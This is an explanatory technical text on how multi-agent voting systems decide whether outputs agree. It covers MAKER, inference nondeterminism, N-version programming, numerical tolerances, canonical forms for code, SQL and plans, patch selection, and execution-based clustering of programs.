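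A lenient parser normally helps avoid false splits. The script in the charity example had to strip the pound sign from "£25" to count the votes correctly. MAKER instead discarded badly formatted replies, because bad formatting was often a sign of muddled reasoning and a one-move reply takes little compute to replace. If a share $v$ of replies survives the filter, the number of replies needed rises only by a factor of $1/v$. Replacing an hour's work by a coding agent takes much more compute.

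The filter did not catch everything. One step took 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13, but some agents read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead. Some of them recorded disk 13 at the bottom of its new peg and others at the top. Because MAKER compares the position as well as the move, it counted these as two different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted the wrong votes together. The right answer won, and its lead grew when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards.

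### What the puzzle supplied

MAKER's prompt gave its agents the strategy for solving the puzzle, which was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone. Under this strategy, each step has exactly one right answer, so two correct agents can't disagree.

Towers of Hanoi moves are also easy to check with code. A few lines would have rejected the attempt to put disk 13 on top of disk 2, and a slightly longer program can solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but they gave the language models no tools because they wanted to find out whether the models could carry out a very long task.

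The position of the disks is also short and complete. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that if $h$ measures the loss at each handoff between agents, the chance of getting through $L$ steps is at most $e^{-(L-1)h}$, however good the votes are. The paper notes that MAKER keeps $h$ close to zero by passing on the full configuration of disks. Over a million steps, even a loss of one in a million per handoff would limit the chance of success to 37%. An agent that hands over a half-finished report with a summary of the remaining work will probably lose far more than that.

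Voting can fail even on a task with all these advantages. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces along a line. They also supplied the strategy, gave each step to a separate call and required a lead of three votes. With the model GPT-5.2, this solved the puzzle in every run at $n = 14$, in none at $n = 15$ and in 96% at $n = 16$. At $n = 15$ the puzzle has a few steps on which the model is wrong more than half the time and tends to make the same mistake. Requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win on those steps. If the right answer to a step has probability 0.45 and a single wrong answer has 0.55, raising the lead from three to ten lowers the chance of getting the step right from 35% to 12%.

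When agents disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have the model look further ahead by writing out eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it. The system then votes on the answers these longer attempts give for the disputed step. This method solved the puzzle in every run at $n = 15$. It can't help if all the agents give the same wrong answer at the start, because the system then accepts that answer without looking ahead.

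Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to handle steps that have no single right answer, such as making a plan. They expect such steps to need inexact matching, perhaps by a language model that decides which outputs are equivalent, and they note that the matching itself could fail. In a small experiment on multiplication, their agents voted on a list of candidates instead. The problem already arises with computer code. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and by half a point on a test of function calls, where the model has to request an action from another program. It attributes the small gains to "answer fragmentation", meaning that correct outputs differ in form and so do not add up to a majority.

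### Identical agents, different text

Identical agents given identical prompts often write different replies, even when the language model's temperature setting is zero. At zero, the model takes the most probable token at every step, which should remove the randomness and make whole replies match.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

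A server usually processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab, a company quoted by the programmer Willison, gives this variation in batch size as the main reason that identical requests get different replies.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On different hardware settings the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead. Everything after that point can differ too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's output on single requests and in batches of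 32. The most probable token changed in only 0.19% of cases, but at that rate, if the changes were independent, 43% of 300-token replies would contain at least one. On GSM8K, a collection of maths problems, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a much larger model 1,000 times and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

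Many of these texts reach the same final answer, so a vote that compares only final answers counts them as agreeing, but some reach different answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. For one reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point.

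There are several ways to prevent this, all with drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues found that doing the calculations in a 32-bit format removed nearly all the variation, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say this takes about twice the memory and computing time. Software can also force the additions into the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows SGLang, a program for running language models, by 34% on average. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried training the model to make its choices less close. The share of GSM8K replies that differed fell to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by between 1.3 and 2.9 points.

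They also warn that a quick test can miss the problem. With a 512-token text, one model's calculations were the same at every batch size they tried, but with a 384-token text, more than half of the steps changed in batches of eight or sixteen.

Even perfect repeatability would not improve a vote among identical agents at temperature zero, because they would all write the same text and five votes would contain no more information than one. Repeatability is more useful for checking a vote afterwards. SGLang lets the user set a random seed for each request, so five agents can draw five different samples that anyone can reproduce later.

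### Correct programs that disagree

Rounding also affects the programs that agents write. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, and adding them from right to left gives 0.6. If two programs add the numbers in these different orders and then test whether the total is above 0.6, they will get opposite results, although a programmer would see no mistake in either.

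Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that small numerical differences can stop a vote from working even when every program is correct. Suppose a specification says to open a valve if the pressure is above 100. From the same sensor readings, one program computes a pressure of 99.9999 and leaves the valve shut, while another computes 100.0001 and opens it. The pressures are nearly equal, but the voter receives only "shut" and "open", so a numerical tolerance can't make the answers match.

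When three programs compute values close to a single threshold, two of them will still agree on what to do, and either action is acceptable. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on fault-tolerant software, explains how a second threshold can prevent a majority. Two programs fall on the same side of the first threshold and continue with the same calculation, while the third does something else. Those two then fall on opposite sides of the second threshold, so the voter receives three different outputs, all of them acceptable.

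This happens rarely, but a control system makes many comparisons. If the pressure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, and the two programs' results differ by 0.0002, the threshold falls between them one time in a million. A system that makes the comparison ten times a second would run into this about once a day on average.

Rounding both pressures to a whole number before comparing them with the limit would fix the example, since both become 100, but it would create the same problem for other pairs. For instance, 100.4999 and 100.5001 would round to 100 and 101, and only the second is above the limit. A tolerance has the same flaw. If the programs treat anything within 0.01 of the limit as equal to it, they agree about 99.9999 and 100.0001 but can disagree about 100.0099 and 100.0101.

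Brilliant and colleagues proved that no such trick can work. They considered programs that compute nearly equal whole numbers without communicating, and asked whether a procedure could convert every nearly equal pair to the same value. Only a procedure that converts all numbers to one constant can do this, because neighbouring numbers must receive the same value. If 1 gets the same value as 2, and 2 the same as 3, and so on, then every number gets the same value, and comparing it with a threshold always gives the same result.

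As a partial solution, each program can send a warning with its output if any of its comparisons was close, and the voter then ignores that output. This leaves fewer votes, and none if every program sends a warning. It works best in systems that start fresh with each set of readings, since the pressure will soon move away from the threshold. Programs that store earlier decisions are harder to handle. If one program marks a sensor as broken and stops using it, and the others do not, their outputs may never agree again. The textbook's only practical suggestion for such systems is to switch to a backup.

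An AI agent on a long task faces much the same problem. An agent that judges a budget just over the limit will write a different plan from one that judges it just under, and comparing the finished plans won't show how close the two judgments were. MAKER avoids this by voting after every move and giving all the agents at the next step the same position, so no agent has a history of its own. The textbook mentions a similar idea, in which programs agree on their intermediate values before comparing results, but calls it impractical for programs written by separate teams.

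Exact match suits true-or-false outputs, but small differences in precision can still cause disagreement when those outputs depend on comparing real numbers. Knight and Leveson prepared for this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, one of the best-known experiments on N-version programming. They collected 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version had to produce 241 true-or-false values for each test, and many of those values depended on comparing real numbers, such as whether two points were more than a certain distance apart. In an earlier experiment with the same task, small differences in precision had made some versions appear to fail. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the programmers the same routine, which compared two numbers to six significant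 digits, and told them to use it for every such comparison.

The routine could make inconsistent comparisons rarer but, by the theorem, could not rule them out. If it rounds to six digits, it will treat 99.9999 as less than 100 and 100.0001 as equal to 100. Two programs that compute these values will then agree on whether the value is above 100 but disagree on whether it is at least 100. A fault in the shared routine could also make all the versions fail together.

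### Choosing a tolerance

The simplest way to compare numerical outputs is to accept any difference up to some limit $\varepsilon$. Stan's *Comparing floating-point numbers*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, gives two versions. An absolute tolerance accepts $x$ and $y$ as equal if

$$|x-y| \le \varepsilon$$

and a relative tolerance accepts them if

$$\frac{2\,|x-y|}{|x|+|y|} \le \varepsilon$$

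An absolute tolerance of 0.01, or one penny, is sensible for the charity's donations. It would be far too strict for a national budget and too loose for a drug dose of 0.003 grams, where it would accept three times the right amount. A relative tolerance adjusts to the size of the numbers but doesn't work at zero. The relative difference between zero and any other number, however small, is 2, the maximum possible. If both agents answer zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so a script needs a separate rule for that case.

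In *On Voting Strategies for Loosely Synchronized Dependable Real-Time Systems*, Aysan, Dobrin and colleagues explain that correct outputs from physical systems differ because hardware is imprecise and computers may read a sensor at slightly different moments. They count an output as correct if it lies within $\sigma/2$ of the true value, so two correct outputs can be as much as $\sigma$ apart. If the true value is 10 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then 9.75 and 10.25 are both correct, and the voter needs a tolerance of 0.5 to group them. But with that tolerance, 10.25 also agrees with the wrong output 10.7. A tolerance small enough to separate those two would also separate 10.25 from 9.75. No tolerance avoids both errors unless wrong answers are usually far from right ones.

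A tolerance also fails to give clean groups, because two answers can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Rounding gives clean groups but separates some nearly equal values, and the chaining method of Tsarev and colleagues can join outputs that are far apart.

Another option is to count how many outputs lie within the tolerance of each one, including itself, and return the output with the highest count. With a tolerance of 0.5, the counts for 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 are two, three and two, so the winner is 10.4. This method does not depend on the order of the outputs and does not join long chains of them into one group. But the three outputs counted for 10.4 do not all agree with each other, since 10.0 and 10.8 differ by more than the tolerance.

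The right tolerance also depends on what happens when the outputs do not match. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can fly and land safely without it. On a Swedish railway that also used two programs, any difference turned the signals red. Designers can use a strict comparison when abstention is safe, but false splits are riskier in a system that always has to produce an answer.

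### Voting without groups

*A theoretical investigation of generalized voters for redundant systems* (Lorczak, Caglayan and Eckhardt, 1989) extended voting to outputs that need not match exactly. Its voters include majority and plurality voters, which sort the outputs into groups, and two others that combine the outputs. The median voter returns the middle value, and the weighted average voter returns an average in which some outputs can count more than others.

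Suppose five programs estimate a temperature as 24.98, 25.00, 25.01, 54.17 and 54.17. Exact match picks 54.17, which has two votes. The mean is 36.67, which is far from every estimate. The median is 25.01. If more than half of the outputs are in the acceptable range, the median must be too, because if it were above or below the range, at least half of the outputs would be as well. Taking the median therefore requires no tolerance or equivalence relation, and nobody has to know in advance how wide the acceptable range is.

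The median needs a majority of acceptable outputs. If the five estimates are 25, 25, 54, 60 and 70, a plurality vote returns 25 and the median is 54. With an odd number of outputs, the median is one that some program produced, so it is acceptable whenever all of them are. That makes it useful for problems with more than one right answer. The textbook's example is an equation with several solutions. For $x^2 = 4$, one correct program may return 2 and another −2. The median of three such outputs is one of the two solutions, but the average can fall between them.

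The median works only for outputs that have a natural order, which rules out programs, plans and moves in a puzzle. Taking a separate median for each part of a longer output can produce a bad answer that no agent proposed. If three agents divide £100 among three projects, and each gives all the money to a different project, the median for every project is zero, so none of the £100 is allocated.

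## What does comparing structure add?

Programs, plans and database queries have no middle value to pick, but a comparison of their parts can ignore differences that would prevent an exact match. The usual method is to parse each output (turn the text into a data structure), rewrite it into a canonical form and then look for exact matches.

Suppose two agents write a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$:

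```python
def total(n):
    # keep a running total
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

```python
def total(n):
    """Add the numbers from 1 to n."""
    result = 0
    for k in range(1, n+1):
        result = result + k
    return result
```

The texts differ on almost every line. A parser turns each one into a syntax tree, with the function at the top, its statements as branches and the parts of each statement as smaller branches. Python's parser drops spacing and ordinary comments but keeps the docstring, a description in triple quotes, so the script deletes it. The script then renames the variables in order of appearance, so in both functions they become `v1`, `v2` and `v3`. The trees are now identical, so the functions count as one answer.

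A third agent writes a single line, `return n * (n + 1) // 2`. This gives the same sum for every $n$ from zero up, but its tree has no loop and renaming can't create one, so the method puts it in a separate group. (For $n = -3$ the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3, so the programs are equivalent only if negative inputs can't occur.)

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) used this kind of voting on syntax trees for short Python problems, and came within about three percentage points of the best method that runs the programs. The renaming must apply only to variables the program itself defines. If it also replaced the names of built-in functions, a program that returns the smallest donation with `min` would match one that returns the largest with `max`.

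Canonical forms also avoid the transitivity problem that tolerances have. If $c(x)$ is the canonical form of $x$, two outputs agree when $c(x) = c(y)$, and this is always an equivalence relation because equality is one. The method takes little computation, since fifty outputs need fifty conversions, whereas comparing every pair would take 1,225 comparisons. The choice of rewrites still matters, because a missing rewrite causes false splits and one that removes something important causes false merges.

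### Which differences matter?

A shopping list with eggs before flour covers the same purchases as one with flour before eggs, but in a recipe, the order in which the cook adds them can change the result. The lists alone don't show whether a script may sort them before comparing them, so whoever sets up the vote has to decide that from the task.

There are at least three ways to compare lists. An ordinary list comparison takes account of order and repeated items, a bag comparison ignores only the order, and a set comparison ignores both. Lists of donations such as £10, £10 and £20 should be compared as bags, because order doesn't affect the total but a set would drop one of the £10 donations.

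The same applies to the program above. Deleting docstrings is harmless if the charity only wants to run the function, but it would delete the answer if the charity had asked the agents to document the function.

### Records in JSON

Agents often return structured data in JSON, a text format made of named fields and lists. One agent might return `{"donor": "Patel", "amount": 25, "tags": ["monthly", "online"]}` and another `{"amount": 25.0, "tags": ["online", "monthly"], "donor": "Patel", "phone": null}`. The order of named fields has no meaning in JSON, so a script can safely sort them. Writing 25.0 as 25 is also safe for an amount of money, though it would be wrong for a software version. JSON lists do have an order, so whether to sort the tags depends on whether their order matters for the task.

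The phone field is harder because a missing field may mean that the agent didn't look for a number, while `null` may mean that it looked and found none. If the instructions define the two as equivalent, the canonical form can drop a `null` field. Otherwise, dropping it may cause a false merge.

*ClaimScope* (2026), which has models audit mathematical claims, uses a scorer that checks five required fields and allows extra ones. This avoids false splits over additions nobody asked for, but a voting script with the same rule would ignore a warning in an extra field. The paper also has an example in which repeats matter. A model gave the input list `[1]` for a two-step calculation, and the checker rejected it because the number of inputs must equal the number of steps. The model changed the list to `[1, 1]`, which passed. A set comparison would have treated the two lists as the same.

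Long records seldom match on every field, so some systems vote on each field separately. *VeriPIE* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a record of what an answer should contain.

### Mathematical expressions

For polynomials in one variable, multiplying out the brackets and sorting the terms by power gives a complete canonical form. Both $(x+1)^2$ and $x(x+2)+1$ become $x^2+2x+1$, and unequal polynomials never end up the same. For other expressions, a computer algebra program can subtract one from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. If it succeeds, the expressions are usually equal, but if it fails, they may still be equal. Simplifying can also remove a difference that matters. For example, it turns $(x^2-1)/(x-1)$ into $x+1$, although the first expression has no value at $x=1$.

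The best measurements of such comparisons come from answer checkers, programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer during training or testing. When a checker rejects a correct answer because its form is unexpected, it makes the same mistake as a voting script that counts two equivalent answers as different.

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject some correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these checkers on four collections of maths problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they recognized only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest collection. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. Rules written for mathematics may miss that 3 hours is 180 minutes, or that an angle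 of $0.5\pi$ is 90°.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. *TinyV* (2025) traces rejections of correct responses mainly to ordinary words in the answer or the reference.

Many of the errors have simpler causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, then gave four checkers the originals paired with the rewrites. The share of pairs they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the checkers were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the pairs. With one of these settings, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. For example, the library could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

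Another checker in the audit used computer algebra. It never rejected a correct answer that it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct answers. A voting script that treats a missing verdict as disagreement would turn all of these into false splits. The same checker accepted numbers that differed by up to 0.01%, which is reasonable for measurements but too loose for counts. It correctly separated 9,000 from 9,001 but treated 10,000 and 10,001 as equal.

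Suppose 40% of agents give the correct answer to a problem and 36% give the same wrong answer. If the test fails to match 14% of the correct answers with the rest and leaves them scattered, the correct group shrinks to 34.4% of agents. It then loses when many agents vote, unless the test also scatters the wrong answers.

These figures may overstate the problem for voting, however, because agents can share a notation that the reference doesn't use. If five agents write 90° and the reference has $0.5\pi$, the agents' answers all match each other even though none matches the reference. This helps most when the agents are copies of one model, because they share the same writing habits.

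Huang and colleagues reduced the errors by asking a small language model to judge only the answers that the rules rejected. The combined checker recognized about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right. A voting script could also ask a model to compare answers that its rules treat as different, but the model's judgements may not be transitive, so the script would lose that advantage of canonical forms.

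### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A query's `SELECT` clause names the columns to return, its `FROM` clause names the tables and its `WHERE` clause gives the conditions. Exact match treats two queries as different even when they differ only in the order of their conditions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives the example of `dept = 'Sales' AND active = 1` and `active = 1 AND dept = 'Sales'`.

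Comparing the queries clause by clause removes that problem. *ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) examined a widely used program that does this and found errors in both directions. The program counted `SELECT MAX(weight) FROM dogs` and a query that sorts the dogs by weight and returns the first weight as different. It also ignored the conditions that link two tables and treated a request for one row as equal to a request for two.

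Another weakness of a graded version is that the score can change when the two queries swap roles. *ROSE* (2026) defines component match as the share of the reference query's clauses that the other query matches. If the reference asks for the names of all dogs, a query for the names of dogs under ten matches every clause and scores 100%. If the queries are swapped, the score falls to two thirds because the age condition has no counterpart. A vote has no reference query, so the result would depend on which agent's answer was treated as the reference.

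Ascoli and colleagues replaced the clause comparison with syntax trees and 26 rewrite rules, in addition to basic rules for details such as capital letters and column order. Many of their rules apply only if the database's design guarantees certain conditions. For example, counting the rows of a table gives the same number as counting the entries in its `dog_id` column if no entry can be empty. The two queries for the heaviest dog are equivalent unless the table is empty, in which case one returns an empty value and the other returns no rows.

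They compared this test with clause matching and with running both queries on the benchmark's database. The figures are the highest error rates for the queries of any system they tested:

| Agreement test | False merges | False splits |
|---|---|---|
| Clause by clause | 6.1% | 28.9% |
| Same result on one database | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Syntax trees with rewrite rules | 0.3% | 2.7% |

A false merge here means grouping two queries that could give different results on some permitted database, even if they agree on the current one. That is the right standard for a query that someone will run every month. If the charity only wants today's answer, two queries with the same result are equally good.

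Most votes on SQL compare query results. The typical procedure in *ReToolSQL* (2026) samples 16 queries, runs them, discards any that fail or return nothing, groups the rest by result, and returns a query from the largest group. Discarding empty results removes many broken queries, but it also removes every correct query when the right answer is empty, as when the charity asks which donors are still waiting for a thank-you letter and none are.

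Comparing results can also lead to both kinds of error. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that leaves out the condition `Salary > 50000` and still passes because everyone in the test data earns more than that. A correct query can fail because its columns are in a different order. You also have to decide whether duplicate rows count. BIRD, a popular benchmark, compares results as sets, so it treats a list of donations with a repeated £10 as equal to one without the repeat.

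Voting can fail to select the right query even when it is among the samples. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIUS-SQL*, found that this happened on 122 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions with one model and on 100 with another. Their system uses structure only to break ties. When results are tied on every other score, it picks the result whose query has the same outline (tables, columns and so on) as queries from the most combinations of model and prompt.

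### Searching for a database that separates two queries

No procedure can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always give the same result. A program can, however, look for a small database on which they differ. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one query that returns every `id` above 1 and another that returns every `id` above 2. Both return the same rows from a table with the values 1, 5 and 9. The paper's tool starts with a one-row table and treats its `id` as an unknown. It translates the two queries into logical constraints, adds the constraint that their results differ, and uses a solver to find that an `id` of 2 satisfies them. If the results can't differ with one row per table, the tool tries two rows, and so on up to five. If it still finds no difference, it has proved the queries equivalent only for databases with at most five rows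 per table.

They ran the tool on ten systems' queries that had returned the same results as BIRD's human-written reference queries on the test database. For the highest-scoring system, the share of matching queries fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, because 207 queries had matched only on the particular data in that database. The tool usually took seconds to find a database on which the two queries returned different results.

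In a sample of 50 such disagreements, the human-written query was most often at fault. The system's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. One ambiguous question asked how many male patients with a certain diagnosis had avoided a hospital stay. One query counted examinations and the other counted patients, but both returned 2 on the test database. No agreement test can determine which count the hospital wanted, but a separating database can show that the two queries give different answers.

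To test whether comparing structure improves a vote, Jha and colleagues gave three versions of their selector the same candidate queries for 1,034 questions. The version that grouped queries by result alone answered 71.28% of the questions correctly. Requiring the structure to match as well lowered this to 70.89%. Adding the search for separating databases, which can also rejoin queries with different structures, raised it to 72.05%. Compared with grouping by result alone, these are differences of only four and eight questions in a single run, so they are weak evidence for any ranking.

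One of their examples shows why the search can still be worth running. Two queries look for accounts with no matching payment, one using `NOT IN` and the other `NOT EXISTS`. They return the same results until a payment arrives with no account number. SQL then can't determine whether an account is missing from the list of payments, so the `NOT IN` query stops returning unmatched accounts, while the `NOT EXISTS` query still returns them.

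### Plans and other graphs

A plan can be written as a graph in which each task is a node and an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second starts. Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired so that every arrow in either graph has a counterpart in the other. When tasks have fixed names, as software packages do in a list of dependencies, the names determine the pairing and the script only has to compare two sets of arrows. When agents choose their own names, the script has to find the pairing. Ten tasks allow 3,628,800 pairings, although practical programs rule out most of them quickly. The script should still take the names into account, because otherwise any two plans consisting of three steps in a row would match, whatever the steps were.

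Equivalent plans can still fail an isomorphism test. Suppose two agents tell the charity to design its donation form, then test the payments, then publish the form, but one of them adds an arrow from designing to publishing. The extra arrow changes nothing, since the other two already imply it, but the graphs no longer match. Deleting every arrow that a longer path implies gives a canonical form for any plan without loops.

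Some differences between correct outputs are harder to remove. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a human audit of 200 verdicts by an automatic checker. In all six cases where the checker wrongly rejected an output, the output described the right surface but divided it into a different mesh of small flat pieces. Meshes are also graphs, and two correct meshes of the same surface can have different numbers of nodes.

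Edit distance allows for imperfect matches. It is the smallest number of changes that turn one graph into the other, where a change adds, deletes or relabels a node, or adds or deletes an arrow. Two graphs agree if the distance is at or below a threshold. Like any test with a tolerance, this one isn't transitive, so graph A can agree with B, and B with C, even if A doesn't agree with C.

It also treats all changes as equally important. Suppose another agent splits "design the form" into "write the text" and "lay out the form", and keeps the rest of the plan. This plan is three changes from the original: one new node, one new arrow and one changed label. Now suppose a different agent tells the charity to publish the form before testing the payments. That plan is two changes away, because it only swaps the labels of the last two steps. Any threshold that accepts the harmless plan also accepts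 the one that opens an untested payment form to the public. Giving more weight to changes of order would fix this example, but someone has to know in advance which changes are dangerous.

Ascoli and colleagues similarly criticize an SQL measure based on edit distance between syntax trees, since equivalent queries can have very different trees. Queries with nearly identical trees can also return very different results. Changing `age < 10` to `age > 10` alters a single symbol but can change every row of the result.

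### Voting on software patches

*Agentless* (2024), an early system for repairing software with a language model, generated 40 patches (sets of changes to existing code) for each bug. It first kept the patches that broke the fewest existing tests and, where possible, passed a new test that the model had written to reproduce the bug. It then normalized the structure of each remaining patch by parsing the code before and after the change into syntax trees, removing the docstrings, and turning both trees back into text in a standard layout. The difference between the two texts was the normalized patch, and the system chose the most frequent one.

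Normalizing patches groups together those that differ only in spacing, line breaks or comments. It doesn't rename variables, so repairs that differ only in variable names remain separate. If the bug report asks only for a corrected docstring, the normalized patch is empty and there is nothing to compare.

Later systems have kept this kind of vote as one stage among several, or dropped it. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reviews submissions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. One of them, TRAE, first asked a language model to pick the majority solution from all the patches, a method taken from another submission. Its results got worse as the number of patches grew. TRAE then switched to grouping the patches by syntax tree and taking the most frequent one, which an agent checks against the bug report. If the agent can't tell whether that patch is correct, the system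 removes duplicates and holds a second vote.

*InfCode-C++* (2025) uses structure only to narrow the set of patches before testing them. It strips changes that affect only formatting or comments, removes equivalent patches, tests the rest and has a language model score any that remain. Because duplicates are removed, the number of agents that wrote each patch doesn't affect which one is chosen.

*EGSS* (2026) points out that voting can't help when several attempts reach the same plausible but wrong repair. Some selectors don't use voting. *TestGRAD* (2026) chooses among patches from six agents using test suites that it keeps revising. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a model to judge one patch from each of three other models. On the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, this method repaired 78.2%, against 76.8% for the best of the three models alone. At least one of the three patches was right for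 84.4% of the bugs, so the judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement over the best single model.

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) combines fragments that recur across patches instead of choosing a whole patch. This method repaired 426 of the 500 bugs, compared with 396 for the best single system in the pool. In one case, the combined patch fixed a bug that none of the original patches had fixed.

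## How can programs be compared by what they do?

A loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ returns the same sum as the formula $n(n+1)/2$ for any $n$ from zero up. Behavioural equivalence therefore puts the two programs in the same group, while comparing their syntax trees separates them.

### Why no test of equivalence is perfect

Strictly speaking, two programs are equivalent if they give the same result on every input. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, ignores its result and returns 0. This second program is equivalent to one that returns 0 straight away exactly when P eventually stops. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

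A voting system therefore runs the programs on a finite set of inputs. One input with different results proves that two programs are not equivalent, but any number of matching results leaves open what happens on the inputs nobody tried. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, give the chance of a false merge. If two programs differ on a share $\delta$ of inputs and the system draws $m$ inputs at random, it misses the difference with probability

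$$(1-\delta)^m$$

With 50 inputs, a difference that affects 10% of inputs goes undetected 0.5% of the time. A difference that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected 61% of the time, and lowering that to 5% takes about 300 inputs.

### Taking a program's fingerprint

The usual method starts by asking a language model for test inputs. The model doesn't have to work out the correct outputs, which is the harder part of writing a test. The system then runs every candidate program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. For each run, it records the result, the type of error, or a timeout. These records make up the program's execution fingerprint. The system groups programs with identical fingerprints and returns one from the largest group. Because fingerprints must match exactly, the order in which programs are compared doesn't affect the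 groups.

Jiang and colleagues, whose syntax-tree vote appeared in the previous section, stop each run after five seconds, round decimals to six places, and record the type of an error but not its message, which can vary from run to run. They return the shortest program from the largest group, and they prefer groups whose programs ran without errors.

Suppose the charity wants to know how many of its donations were at least £50, and four agents write these functions:

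```python
def count_a(donations):
    return len([d for d in donations if d >= 50])

def count_b(donations):
    n = 0
    for d in donations:
        if d >= 50:
            n = n + 1
    return n

def count_c(donations):
    return sum(d > 50 for d in donations)

def count_d(donations):
    if max(donations) < 50:
        return 0
    return sum(1 for d in donations if d >= 50)
```

A and B are correct. C leaves out donations of exactly £50. D stops with an error on an empty list, which has no maximum. The system tries the first three inputs in this table:

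| Program | `[10, 60, 200]` | `[20, 30]` | `[]` | `[50, 80]`, added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | ValueError | 2 |

On those three inputs, programs A, B and C have the same fingerprint and win by three votes to one. The system returns C because it is the shortest of the three, but C is wrong, while A and B are right. Adding the input `[50, 80]` separates C from A and B, and the system then returns A.

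Random inputs would probably not have helped. If each list holds three donations drawn evenly from £1 to £1,000, there is an 86% chance that none of 50 lists includes the boundary value of £50. A person who had read the task would try £50 almost immediately.

If the charity never runs the function on an empty list, program D is as good as A and B, and testing on the empty list has caused a false split. So testing leads to false merges when inputs are missing and to false splits when it includes inputs that can't occur in practice.

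### Where the method came from

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early use of this kind of grouping. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. It discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement. A separate model then generated new inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on those inputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. With 100,000 programs per problem, grouping raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%. With ten submissions, the correct group only has to be among the ten largest, which is easier than winning a vote.

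*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) introduced MBR-Exec, which picks a program without forming groups. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a rule also used in machine translation that chooses the candidate with the lowest expected error. In the version Jiang and colleagues tested, a program earns a point each time another program gives the same result on the same input. If $o_{ik}$ is the result of program $i$ on input $k$, its score is

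$$S(i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(o_{ik} = o_{jk})$$

On the four inputs in the table, A and B score 10 each, and C and D score 8.

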